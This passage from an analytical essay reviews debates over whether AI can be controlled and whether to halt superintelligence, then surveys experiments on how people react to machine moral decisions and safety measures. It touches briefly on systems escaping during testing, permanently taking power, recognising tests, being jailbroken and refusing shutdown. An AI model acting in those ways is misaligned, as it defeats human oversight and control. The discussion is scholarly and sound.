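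Yampolskiy and Fox admit that this may be impossible. Errors multiply as systems become more complex, and a single bug would void the guarantee. Löb's theorem is also an obstacle. It implies that a consistent formal system can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. To verify a successor that reasons by the same methods, an AI would have to prove that those methods are sound, and therefore that its own reasoning is sound.

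They do see one reason for hope, which is that a system that wants to help people has a reason to keep that goal, because changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Similarly, Gandhi wouldn't take a pill that made him want to kill. In the interview, however, Yampolskiy argued that a very intelligent machine would discard its friendliness as a bias, as some people raised to serve God abandon their faith. Muehlhauser replied that people aren't built to pursue one consistent set of goals, and that some kinds of AI might be. Nobody has yet built the kind of system they were arguing about, and the analogies with Gandhi and lapsed believers are weak evidence of how one would behave.

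By the time of *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy had concluded that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, cannot be controlled. He thinks people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". The last claim goes too far, because cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 1% would be an enormous achievement and would give people good reason to be less afraid.

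His claim of impossibility also concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher whom he quotes at length, warns that calling a problem impossible rules out every method anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute the claim.

### Someone has to define harm

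Someone has to decide what a specification should contain, including what counts as harm, whose intentions the system should serve, and what happens when those intentions conflict. Safety work therefore involves ethics even when the engineers never mention it.

*SURE* (2026), a framework for making language models safe, uses a definition of harmlessness that covers politics, profanity and sexuality as well as hate. It also tells models to avoid specific medical, legal or financial advice unless they are sharing facts from reliable sources. *SURE* acknowledges that some of this may reflect South Korean values. A model that refuses to discuss politics may seem safe in one country and censored in another. Refusing medical advice also protects some people but leaves others worse off, such as patients who can't afford a doctor.

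Yampolskiy could answer that people can agree on the worst harms without agreeing on everything. According to *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), researchers working on language models have converged on three minimal norms: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These norms are enough to start with, and developers don't have to settle moral philosophy to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide. But the norms can conflict, as when someone asks which drug combinations are lethal. A nurse may ask in order to protect a patient, and someone else may ask in order to poison one. If the model can't tell them apart, its developers have to choose between refusing the nurse and risking helping the poisoner.

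Yampolskiy and Fox's programme needs much more than a minimal code. They argue that a machine built to maximise one human value would neglect the rest. A machine that maximised happiness, for example, might wire everyone's brain for constant pleasure. So they want a machine's goals to include all human values, although they believe those values are inconsistent and differ between societies. This is a harder moral problem than the one Yampolskiy criticised machine ethics for failing to solve.

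Recent work treats machine ethics and alignment as partners more often than as rivals. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes how the two fields grew up mostly apart, machine ethics in moral theory and alignment in technical safety, and began to converge as alignment researchers found that they needed moral content. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that, from the perspective of machine ethics, a machine aligned with human values would itself be an artificial moral agent. On this view, Yampolskiy and Fox would be trying to build a version of the artificial moral agents that Yampolskiy set out to avoid.

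Machine ethics and AI safety research have not fully converged. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, found that technical work often ignores the question of which values to choose. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a paper on the divide between safety and ethics research, argues that researchers often treat alignment as a formal property and substitute test scores for moral standards. A good score might then reassure people who would reject the standard it is based on.

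Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. For example, even if a system allocated hospital beds without hurting anyone more than necessary, patients could reasonably ask who gave its owner the right to decide.

### The argument for a halt

If nobody can show that a system is safe, one cautious response is not to build it. In 2013, Yampolskiy called research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) unethical. He proposed review boards that would separate AGI research from research on systems for limited tasks, such as sorting mail. The boards would restrict or ban AGI research, possibly with an exception for work on safety.

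*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI presented at a conference in 2026, makes the case for a halt in more detail. They think humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including mass unemployment and large cyberattacks, but could not recover from a system that permanently took power away from people or killed them all. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and developers haven't even solved easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. They conclude that the world should not build superintelligence until people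 have dealt with the danger.

These arguments depend mostly on the risk that a serious failure would be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, which can't work if no one can recover from the first serious one. Irreversibility also makes it harder to meet the demand for proof of safety. A drug company can show that a drug is reasonably safe by testing it on a small group of volunteers, but it's hard to see what the equivalent would be for a system that might escape during testing.

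Some AI companies hope to use early AGI systems for alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that people would first have to align those systems, or at least control them well enough to get trustworthy work from them. They argue that nobody should take that risk, though they don't claim that the plan must fail.

### What waiting would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people are also dying without superintelligence. He estimates that 170,000 die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

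His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33%.

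The 97% limit shows the weakness of using average life expectancy as a guide. At a risk of 97%, the average rises from 40 years to 42, but everyone almost certainly dies immediately. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist. He notes his 2003 argument that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse the paper's stance, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view.

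In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But when Bostrom allows for safety research, some delay is often best in his model. To illustrate with numbers that are not Bostrom's, suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk and that 1% of people would die during a year's wait. Launching today would benefit an expected 80 of every 100 people. After a year, 99 would still be alive, so waiting would be better for the group if the risk had fallen below about 19%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If the risk is extreme and safety hardly improves, never launching is best in his model.

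Bostrom suggests that in many cases developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of it as well as new training. Bostrom's approach makes sense only if developers can contain such a system while they study it.

A halt also has to bind rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China and enforced worldwide, which would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors could check compliance because advanced training takes thousands of expensive chips. This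 partly answers Yampolskiy, who told Muehlhauser that the first such AI might be built in a garage and that strict limits on technology were neither practical nor desirable.

Controlling chips isn't enough, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. They therefore want to ban some research as well. They acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but think the present race carries greater risks of both tyranny and extinction.

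Nobody has agreed on when a halt should end. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, October 2025). It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. Scher and colleagues suggest other conditions, including years of success in solving alignment problems, but leave the details open. Leaders could also add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each condition might be sensible, but together they could turn a pause into a ban. A vague condition, however, would let an impatient government declare it met.

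### Who controls the machines

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, looks for a middle way between a ban and no regulation. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he argues that people have to accept the motives evolution gave them but can choose the motives of machines. He wants machines to value the long-term life satisfaction of everyone, with special concern for the least happy. Because machines more intelligent than people would change who holds power, he thinks democratic politics should decide such high-stakes questions, rather than engineers alone.

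He warns that lobbyists usually determine policy when the public isn't interested. So he calls for public education and a broad movement to regulate machines' motives, backed by international treaties. If he's right, calming people too early could be dangerous, because worried voters are the ones likely to demand regulation.

Hibbard opposes a ban because the benefits would be hard to resist and outlaw groups could work in secret. He would rather fund regulated developers so that they stay ahead, and use their superintelligent machines to detect outlaws. But this assumes the regulated machines are safe, which Scher and colleagues say nobody can yet ensure.

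Bryson and Kime argue that the danger lies with the people who control AI, who may be careless or malicious. They recommend auditing AI systems much as people audit one another, and taking the same care with AI in defence, power supplies or political propaganda as with any other technology used there. They also suspect that treating AI as an alien new danger helps those who profit from the status quo. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that presenting misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps companies avoid accountability. Companies may well benefit from the fear of rogue machines, but that isn't evidence that the fear is mistaken.

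Hibbard's view and Bryson and Kime's both imply that work on the machine alone can't remove the grounds for fear. Such work could even add to them. A dictator's soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a well-aligned weapon wouldn't, and Hibbard warns that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without citizen soldiers. A halt to new development wouldn't necessarily help either. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so someone who fears surveillance by today's systems would still have reason to.

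### Which premises evidence can test

Much of the disagreement is about facts, though no experiment can determine how much risk is too much, whether future generations count, or whose values a machine should serve.

Researchers can test whether trained values and constraints hold in new situations by giving current systems opportunities to break their rules. Failures would support the claim that nobody can yet align these systems reliably. Passing the tests would be weaker evidence against that claim, since a more capable system might behave differently or recognise the test. Testing successive models could also show whether safety is improving and how quickly, which greatly affects how long Bostrom would wait. His assumption that AI could raise life expectancy to 1,400 years is much harder to check, and faster drug discovery would be only weak evidence for it.

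The history of other halts is relevant to whether rivals would comply and whether a temporary ban would end. Investigations of incidents can show how often harm came from the system's own behaviour and how often from a careless or malicious operator. This would help test Bryson and Kime's view, at least for current systems. Yampolskiy predicts that people won't tolerate mistakes from a machine even when it makes fewer than a person would. Psychologists can test that by describing the same mistake to two groups and telling only one that a machine made it.

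## Experiments on reactions to machines that make moral decisions

Psychologists usually study reactions to a machine's moral decisions with two versions of a short story, one in which a person decides and one in which a machine does. They give each participant one version at random and compare the average answers. A difference larger than chance would explain comes from how people see the decision-maker, because the versions are otherwise the same or nearly the same.

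In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported a series of experiments on these reactions. They measured aversion by asking participants how acceptable it was for the person or the machine to decide, and didn't ask about fear.

### The same decision by a person and by a machine

For the first experiment, Bigman and Gray recruited 242 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Everyone read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and the other half read that a computer program would. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the driver or program was appropriate for making these decisions, should make them, and should be forbidden from making them. Their answers, combined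 into a single acceptability score, averaged 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program.

That gap is very large for a psychology experiment. But 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, so the average participant was closer to undecided than to outraged.

Bigman and Gray then tested medical and military decisions. In the medical story, a car hits a boy and probably leaves him paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military story, either a colonel or a system called CompNet fires a missile at a terrorist in a crowded suburb.

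| Decision | What participants read about the result | Person | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in driving | Nothing | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | Nothing | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Missile strike | It misses the terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Missile strike | It fails as above, or kills the terrorist and slightly injures bystanders (average of both) | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
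| Jason's operation | He dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Jason's operation | He recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Jason's operation | The decider succeeds 75% or 95% of the time | 2.94 | 2.49 | 0.45 |

When Jason died, participants judged the machine more harshly than the doctor for the same decision, much as Yampolskiy would have predicted. But they also rated the machine lower than the doctor when Jason recovered, so intolerance of mistakes can't fully explain their judgments, and many people seem to object to a machine making the decision at all.

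Participants did care about results, though. In the experiment with both successful and failed missile strikes, success raised the ratings of the colonel and the machine by similar amounts. HealthComp's rating when it saved Jason (2.71) was about the same as Dr. Jones's when Jason died (2.81). This comparison is rough, because the ratings come from separate experiments and only the participants who read about Jason's death also read that HealthComp had no compassion.

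Reactions also depend on the kind of mistake. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews many experiments in which people found a crash less acceptable when a driverless car caused it than when a human driver did, and blamed the car more. But people are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they suspect the person of doing it on purpose. When a driver and a partly automated car both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the driver more.

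Yampolskiy's prediction therefore holds for crashes but not for every kind of error. People do generally hold machines to a high standard. In a German survey that Bonnefon and colleagues describe, participants thought human experts were wrong 20–30% of the time when predicting who would default on a loan or commit another crime, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time.

### Why people object

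Bigman and Gray propose that people object to machines making moral decisions because they think such decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. In the parole experiment, participants rated the mental capacities of a supercomputer and a human committee from 1 to 5. The computer averaged 2.73 for thinking and planning, compared with 3.88 for the committee. For feelings such as pain, guilt and compassion, it averaged 1.20, compared with 3.70 for the committee. When Bigman and Gray controlled for these ratings, the gap in acceptability shrank by about 60%.

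Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about the computer but couldn't assign their views of its mind, so the evidence that those views cause the aversion is weaker than it looks. Someone who hates the idea of a computer granting parole may call it unintelligent for that reason.

A better test used a human decider, a colonel who orders a missile strike. Researchers described him as having either a high or a low capacity to think, and either a high or a low capacity to feel. His acceptability was 3.27 with a high capacity to think and 2.71 with a low one, and 3.24 with a high capacity to feel and 2.76 with a low one. So people want whoever makes a moral decision to be able to think and feel, at least when the decider is human.

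A more recent study suggests that chatbots' fluent talk about feelings hasn't much changed how people see machines, and that people will blame a machine they believe feels nothing. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated AI systems, animals, objects and other entities. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

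If Bigman and Gray are right, machine ethics might improve a machine's decisions by giving it better principles, but it wouldn't give the machine the feelings that people think it needs. If engineers could somehow supply real feelings, they would also create moral patients, a prospect that worries Cave and colleagues.

### Attempts to reduce the aversion

Bigman and Gray tried three remedies, all with the story about Jason. One was to make the machine an adviser. They asked 100 people who should decide about the operation. Only 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp.

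Most people were therefore happy to involve a machine as an adviser, but that role removes the autonomy they object to. Limiting machines to advice may be sensible in a hospital, and it's how Corti works in emergency calls, but it doesn't make autonomous machines more acceptable.

An adviser's popularity also doesn't show that people will use its advice well. Ladak and colleagues mention a Belgian man who believed that a chatbot was sentient, asked it for moral advice about his anxiety over climate change, and later died by suicide. One case can't show how much the advice contributed to his death, but it illustrates that leaving the final decision to a person offers little protection if that person trusts the adviser too much.

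Another remedy was to make the machine seem to have feelings. Of 240 participants, some heard HealthComp describe its emotions in an expressive voice, and the rest heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version scored 2.43 for acceptability and the flat one 2.29, which isn't a significant difference. Bigman and Gray suspect that the expressive machine gained some approval for seeming to have a mind and lost some for being creepy. But participants rated its capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5, so most of them probably didn't believe it had emotions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would react to a machine they thought had feelings.

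The last remedy Bigman and Gray tested was expertise. They asked 201 people to choose between HealthComp and Dr. Jones. When both made successful decisions 75% of the time, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% did. The other 28% preferred the doctor, although at those rates his decisions would turn out badly for 20 more patients in every 100.

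Expertise affected participants' judgments much less when they rated one decider at a time than when they had to choose between a doctor and a machine. 482 people read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then rated either a doctor or a machine with a success rate of 75% or 95%. The higher rate made no significant difference. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, slightly below the 2.94 for a doctor with a 75% rate. Participants gave the machine little credit for beating the doctors' average, even though they had been told what it was.

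However, the aversion was fairly small in this experiment. Bigman and Gray report an effect size of 0.34, which would mean that the decider explained about a third of the variation in ratings, but their test statistic implies 0.034, or about 3%. The gap of 0.45 is also the smallest in the table. Reading about the decider's three years of experience and its success rate may have reduced participants' aversion, although comparing separate experiments provides only weak evidence for this.

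Familiarity may help too. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) ran three surveys of about 100 people each on 18 decisions, including how closely a car should follow the one ahead and how long a criminal should spend in prison. People were more willing to let computers make a decision if they had already heard of computers making it. Age made no difference, and no personality measure consistently predicted who preferred computers. Telling participants that a human could override the computer also had no significant effect. A doctor who can overrule a machine has a smaller role than one who decides with a computer's advice, which may explain why so many people chose the doctor with a computer adviser even though the override made no significant difference here.

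To test whether familiarity causes acceptance, Kramer and colleagues asked 177 people about kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing donors who aren't a good match for them. Participants said whether humans or computers should run an exchange, read a short article about how exchanges work, and answered again. On average they moved 0.49 points towards computers on a five-point scale. Everyone read some version of the article, so part of the shift may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. However, their views on unrelated decisions hardly changed.

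In a follow-up, Kramer and colleagues asked participants to imagine hearing from a trusted authority that computers already coordinate kidney exchanges. This moved them 0.78 points towards computers. Other participants imagined hearing this and also that nobody had enough data to say whether computers did the job better than people. They moved 0.29 points towards humans. People apparently took the use of a machine as a sign that it worked, unless they were told that evidence was missing. A company could therefore make its machine more acceptable by announcing that others already use it, without any evidence that it is good.

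### Machines that apply rules people have already settled

Bigman and Gray's machines had to decide what to do, but a machine can also have the simpler job of moral compliance. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that people prefer machines to humans in this role.

In the first four experiments, participants read about a company that wanted to behave ethically, for instance by preventing abuses in its factories. Either an executive or an AI system called Evalu8 made sure the company followed the rules. Participants then rated their willingness to buy from the company on a scale of 1 to 7. For running shoes, the average was 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. Among Australian students, the averages were 5.14 and 4.64 for milk, and 4.86 and 4.48 for T-shirts. The gap was larger for a bank, at 5.24 to 4.21. The bank score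 also covered whether the AI's or executive's conduct was appropriate.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people prefer the AI because they don't suspect it of ulterior motives. Participants in the bank experiment rated such motives at 3.02 out of 7 for the AI and 4.36 for the executive. This is plausible, since an AI doesn't benefit from a bonus. But Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately drew attention in the stories to the money that the company or its executives stood to make, because compliance rules exist to restrain self-interest. They therefore compared a machine with a person who had a conflict of interest. Participants might have viewed an independent inspector more favorably than the executive.

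The fourth experiment also counts against their explanation. Nyilasy and colleagues told half the participants that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics. If the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of bad motives, this information should have removed it. But willingness to buy fell from 4.85 to 3.49 with the AI and from 4.53 to 3.19 with the human, so the AI kept its lead of about 0.3. Nyilasy and colleagues reply that participants still suspected the human more because the belief that people are selfish is deeply held. They may be right, but something else could also explain the preference. With the AI, a single report of misconduct reduced willingness to buy by more than four times the AI's original lead over the human.

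The fifth experiment directly compared compliance and moral decision-making. The 302 participants read about a clothing company that wanted to treat workers fairly but could make more money by cheating. About half read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them, while the rest read that it had no standards and needed someone to decide what they should be. Participants then used a slider to show whether they thought an AI or a man called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), with 50 meaning no preference.

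The average was 46.89 for applying the standards and 34.47 for deciding on them, both on the human side of 50. People were clearly more open to AI when the rules already existed, but the experiment doesn't show that they preferred it to a human. Given how much the answers varied, the average for applying the standards is too close to 50 to show a clear preference either way. The AI may no longer have come out ahead because Everett wasn't described as an executive, although the question had also changed.

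Although the average was near 50, many participants must have chosen points near the ends of the slider, because the standard deviation was about 38 and evenly spread answers would give about 29. Some wrote that an AI has no selfish motives, and others that moral questions need a human. Either choice by the company would therefore please one group and annoy the other.

The score of 34.47 also shows that the aversion Bigman and Gray found appeared again years later, with different participants and a different question.

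A robot that refuses a plainly dangerous order is also applying a settled rule, but it has to disobey someone to do so. For *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) wrote ten short scenarios in which a person gives a robot a risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either obeys, refuses and says it is concerned that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. The 54 participants read one response to each order and rated the robot from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and suggested a safer way.

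The difference is enormous, and a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse it. But the participants' average age was 22, most of them lived in Ukraine, and they were reading about robots instead of dealing with one. Every order was clearly risky, so the experiment can't show how much trust a robot loses when it refuses a safe order. It also included no blunt refusals. (Kuzmenko and Shvai report trust scores for simulated robots as well, but these come from a formula based partly on the same ratings and aren't further evidence about people.)

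These participants could see that the disobedient robot was right, so their trust in it doesn't necessarily conflict with the fear of losing control. People might respond very differently to a robot that refused to switch itself off, or that disobeyed for reasons its owner couldn't follow.

### Whose lives should the machine protect?

People may not want to use machines that follow the ethics they endorse. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approve of driverless cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in cars that save their passengers.

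Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car about to crash can kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. In 100 such crashes, cars that minimise deaths would kill 100 people and cars that protect their passengers would kill 300. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so nearly everyone is safer if all cars minimise deaths. But a buyer chooses only her own car, and whatever the other cars do, she's safer in one that protects its passenger. If every buyer reasons this way, the crashes kill 300 people instead of 100.

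This is a problem for the idea that ethical design will calm people's fears. The rule that people endorse for everyone would give passengers a new reason to be afraid, because their own car might decide to kill them. Pedestrians would have more to fear under a rule that reassured passengers.

People may also want a machine to follow different rules from a human. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz used a story about a coal mine where a train with no brakes is about to kill four miners. A repairman, a robot or another AI system can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one. Malle and Scheutz found that people blame a human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blame a robot more for doing nothing.

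However, the pattern is too fragile to be a good basis for a robot's principles. It appeared when the pictures with the story showed a mechanical-looking robot but not when they showed a humanoid one, and earlier work in the same laboratory found that it can disappear if the wording emphasises the victim.

Baum and colleagues predicted that people wouldn't trust a hospital robot that left a dying patient to save more patients later. Malle and Scheutz's participants were fairly tolerant of a robot that sacrificed one person for four, which suggests that some people might accept the hospital robot's choice. But switching a train saves four people who are already in danger, while the hospital robot would abandon a patient for emergencies that may never happen. Researchers would have to test the hospital case itself to find out how people react.

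### From acceptance to fear

None of these experiments tests whether giving a machine an ethical framework makes people less afraid of it. Bigman and Gray mention the murderous computers of science fiction, but their participants rated how acceptable a decision-maker was. They suggest that HealthComp's emotional voice unnerved people, which is the closest they come to fear, but they didn't measure whether it did.

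Most of the experiments don't vary the machine's ethics. Bigman and Gray presented HealthComp and CompNet as statistical systems and never told participants that either followed moral principles. In the first four experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, both the AI and the human had completed ethical training, so the results don't isolate its effect. Their fifth experiment is more relevant because adding outside standards moved opinion 12 points towards the AI. Kuzmenko and Shvai did vary the robot's conduct, and trust changed greatly. But they measured trust in a robot that people saw behaving well, which is different from fear of one whose future behaviour is unknown.

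Aversion and fear can also occur separately, so acceptance or trust can change without a change in fear. Someone might happily buy shoes from a company that uses an AI inspector, which could never hurt him, and still fear autonomous weapons.

The cases were also mostly imaginary, and participants had nothing at stake. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people might answer differently if their own child's life were in danger. In the research on driverless cars, people's preferences changed when they merely imagined themselves as passengers. Real stakes could increase the aversion or reduce it. A parent choosing between a doctor with a 75% success rate and a machine with a 95% success rate might drop her objections to machines.

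A direct test would measure people's fear before and after they interacted with a real machine. One group would use a machine with a working ethical safeguard, such as a deontic filter, and know about it. A second group would use the same machine without the safeguard, and a third would use the unprotected machine but be told that it had one. If fear fell as much in the third group as in the first, the description alone would be enough to calm people, even when it was false. Kramer and colleagues' results suggest this could happen, because their participants viewed computers more favorably after hearing only that someone already used them.

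## Experiments on reactions to safety measures, oversight and precaution

Advocates of ethical and safe machines often assume that safety measures will reassure the public. Winfield, Michael and colleagues want standards and processes that assure the safety of ethical machines and "hence build public trust and confidence" (*Machine Ethics*, the introduction to a journal's special issue). Researchers can test whether safety measures have this psychological effect by telling some people about a measure, telling others nothing, and comparing their reactions.

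These experiments usually measure which machine people prefer, how much they use it or how much they trust it, and only occasionally how threatened they feel. Trust scores are also hard to compare across studies. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on trust in robots and found that ten didn't define trust and nine relied on questions the researchers had written for their own studies.

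### Evidence that the machine makes fewer mistakes

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human input. If people object to such weapons on principle, evidence that they are accurate shouldn't change many minds.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested this on 999 Americans. Participants read that a United Nations force in Nigeria had learned of a suspected insurgent training camp in a village. The commander could send either a drone whose human pilot chooses the target or one whose computer program does. Everyone read that a strike might hit civilians by mistake, and some groups also read how often each kind of drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations. Participants then said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

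| What participants read about the risk of mistakes | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | – | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 2.0 times as high | about 13% |
| The human-piloted drone is slightly riskier | 10.2 times as high | about 61% |
| The human-piloted drone is much riskier | 1.2 times as high (not significant) | about 66% |

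Only the 7% comes directly from Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka. The other shares are estimates that follow from their odds ratios.

A slight advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to turn a small minority into a majority. Part of the reason is that people start out expecting the autonomous drone to make more mistakes, and the accuracy figures corrected that belief. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the human-piloted one about 37%.

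But roughly a third of participants still wanted a human pilot when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. Increasing the machine's advantage persuaded few of them, if any, so their objection probably isn't about mistakes. Some participants in the group that was given no figures wrote that killing should be left to people, or that computers have no compassion. In a follow-up survey, participants who cared more about human dignity were more likely to choose the human pilot, although many of them switched to the machine when the pilot was even slightly riskier.

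The experiment may overstate how easily people give up a moral objection. Participants had to choose one of the drones, so someone who opposed the whole strike still counted as preferring a weapon. The warning about civilians also drew everyone's attention to accuracy. The political scientist Charli Carpenter similarly criticized an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz, which found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when they are more useful than the alternatives. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she argued that his scenarios led people to weigh outcomes and disregard morality. In her view, they measured when people will depart from their moral concerns rather than what those concerns are.

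Carpenter's own survey asked for opinions without a scenario and found about 55% of Americans opposed. Horowitz (2016) used that survey as the starting point for *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*. The two methods measure different things. A commander might have to choose between a more accurate machine and a less accurate pilot, so it's useful to know which people would prefer in that situation. But someone who reluctantly picks the machine to save civilians may remain just as uneasy about it.

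The effect of accuracy also appears outside the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Support was higher overall in China, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

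Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that public support for a ban on autonomous weapons may not last if the weapons become more accurate than people. A campaign that relied only on the fear of malfunctions would lose its argument once data showed that the weapons were accurate.

### Letting people adjust the machine

People can also become more willing to use a machine when they have some control over it, even if they know it makes mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how high-school students had done in a standardised maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model that they knew missed a student's percentile rank by 17.5 points on average.

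When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% among those who could move each prediction by up to 10 points, and 73% among those who could replace half of the predictions with their own. Because the model predicted better than most participants, those who could adjust its predictions made smaller errors and earned more.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people need before they will use a model. Of those who couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could change them by up to 10 points and 68% of those who could change them by only 2. A 2-point change makes hardly any difference when the model is wrong by 17.5 points on average. People apparently wanted a say in the result, and a very small one satisfied them nearly as much as a larger one.

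This seems to conflict with Kramer and colleagues' finding that people were no more willing to let a computer decide when they read that a human could override it. But participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments could make the changes themselves, whereas in Kramer and colleagues' survey an unnamed person held the override, much as a company controls the stop button in its data centre. Such a safeguard may do little to ease the fear of losing control among people who cannot use it themselves.

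Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's use of an algorithm, not their worry about it, and the task was predicting test scores, which isn't frightening. A nervous passenger might welcome a brake pedal and still be nervous. The results do suggest a reason designers might provide one, which is that some control could make passengers more willing to use the vehicle.

A human overseer may not intervene at the right moment. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, under uncertainty and with advice from a robot. They concluded, as the title *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* indicates, that people trusted the advice too much. Bigman and Gray's participants, who liked machines best as advisers, may have been relying on the doctor to judge the advice independently.

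### Certificates, proofs and someone to blame

Few people will adjust a military drone or read its test results. Most have to rely on someone else to check it, and a certificate is supposed to show that the check was done.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski et al., 2025) compared a certificate with a mathematical proof. Its 520 participants, recruited in Germany, imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank to invest. One group got an AI adviser called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second group read that the TÜV, a German agency best known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot's processes, and a third read that FinBot had a formal proof of correctness. The fourth group got a human adviser, Holger Müller, who also had a certificate.

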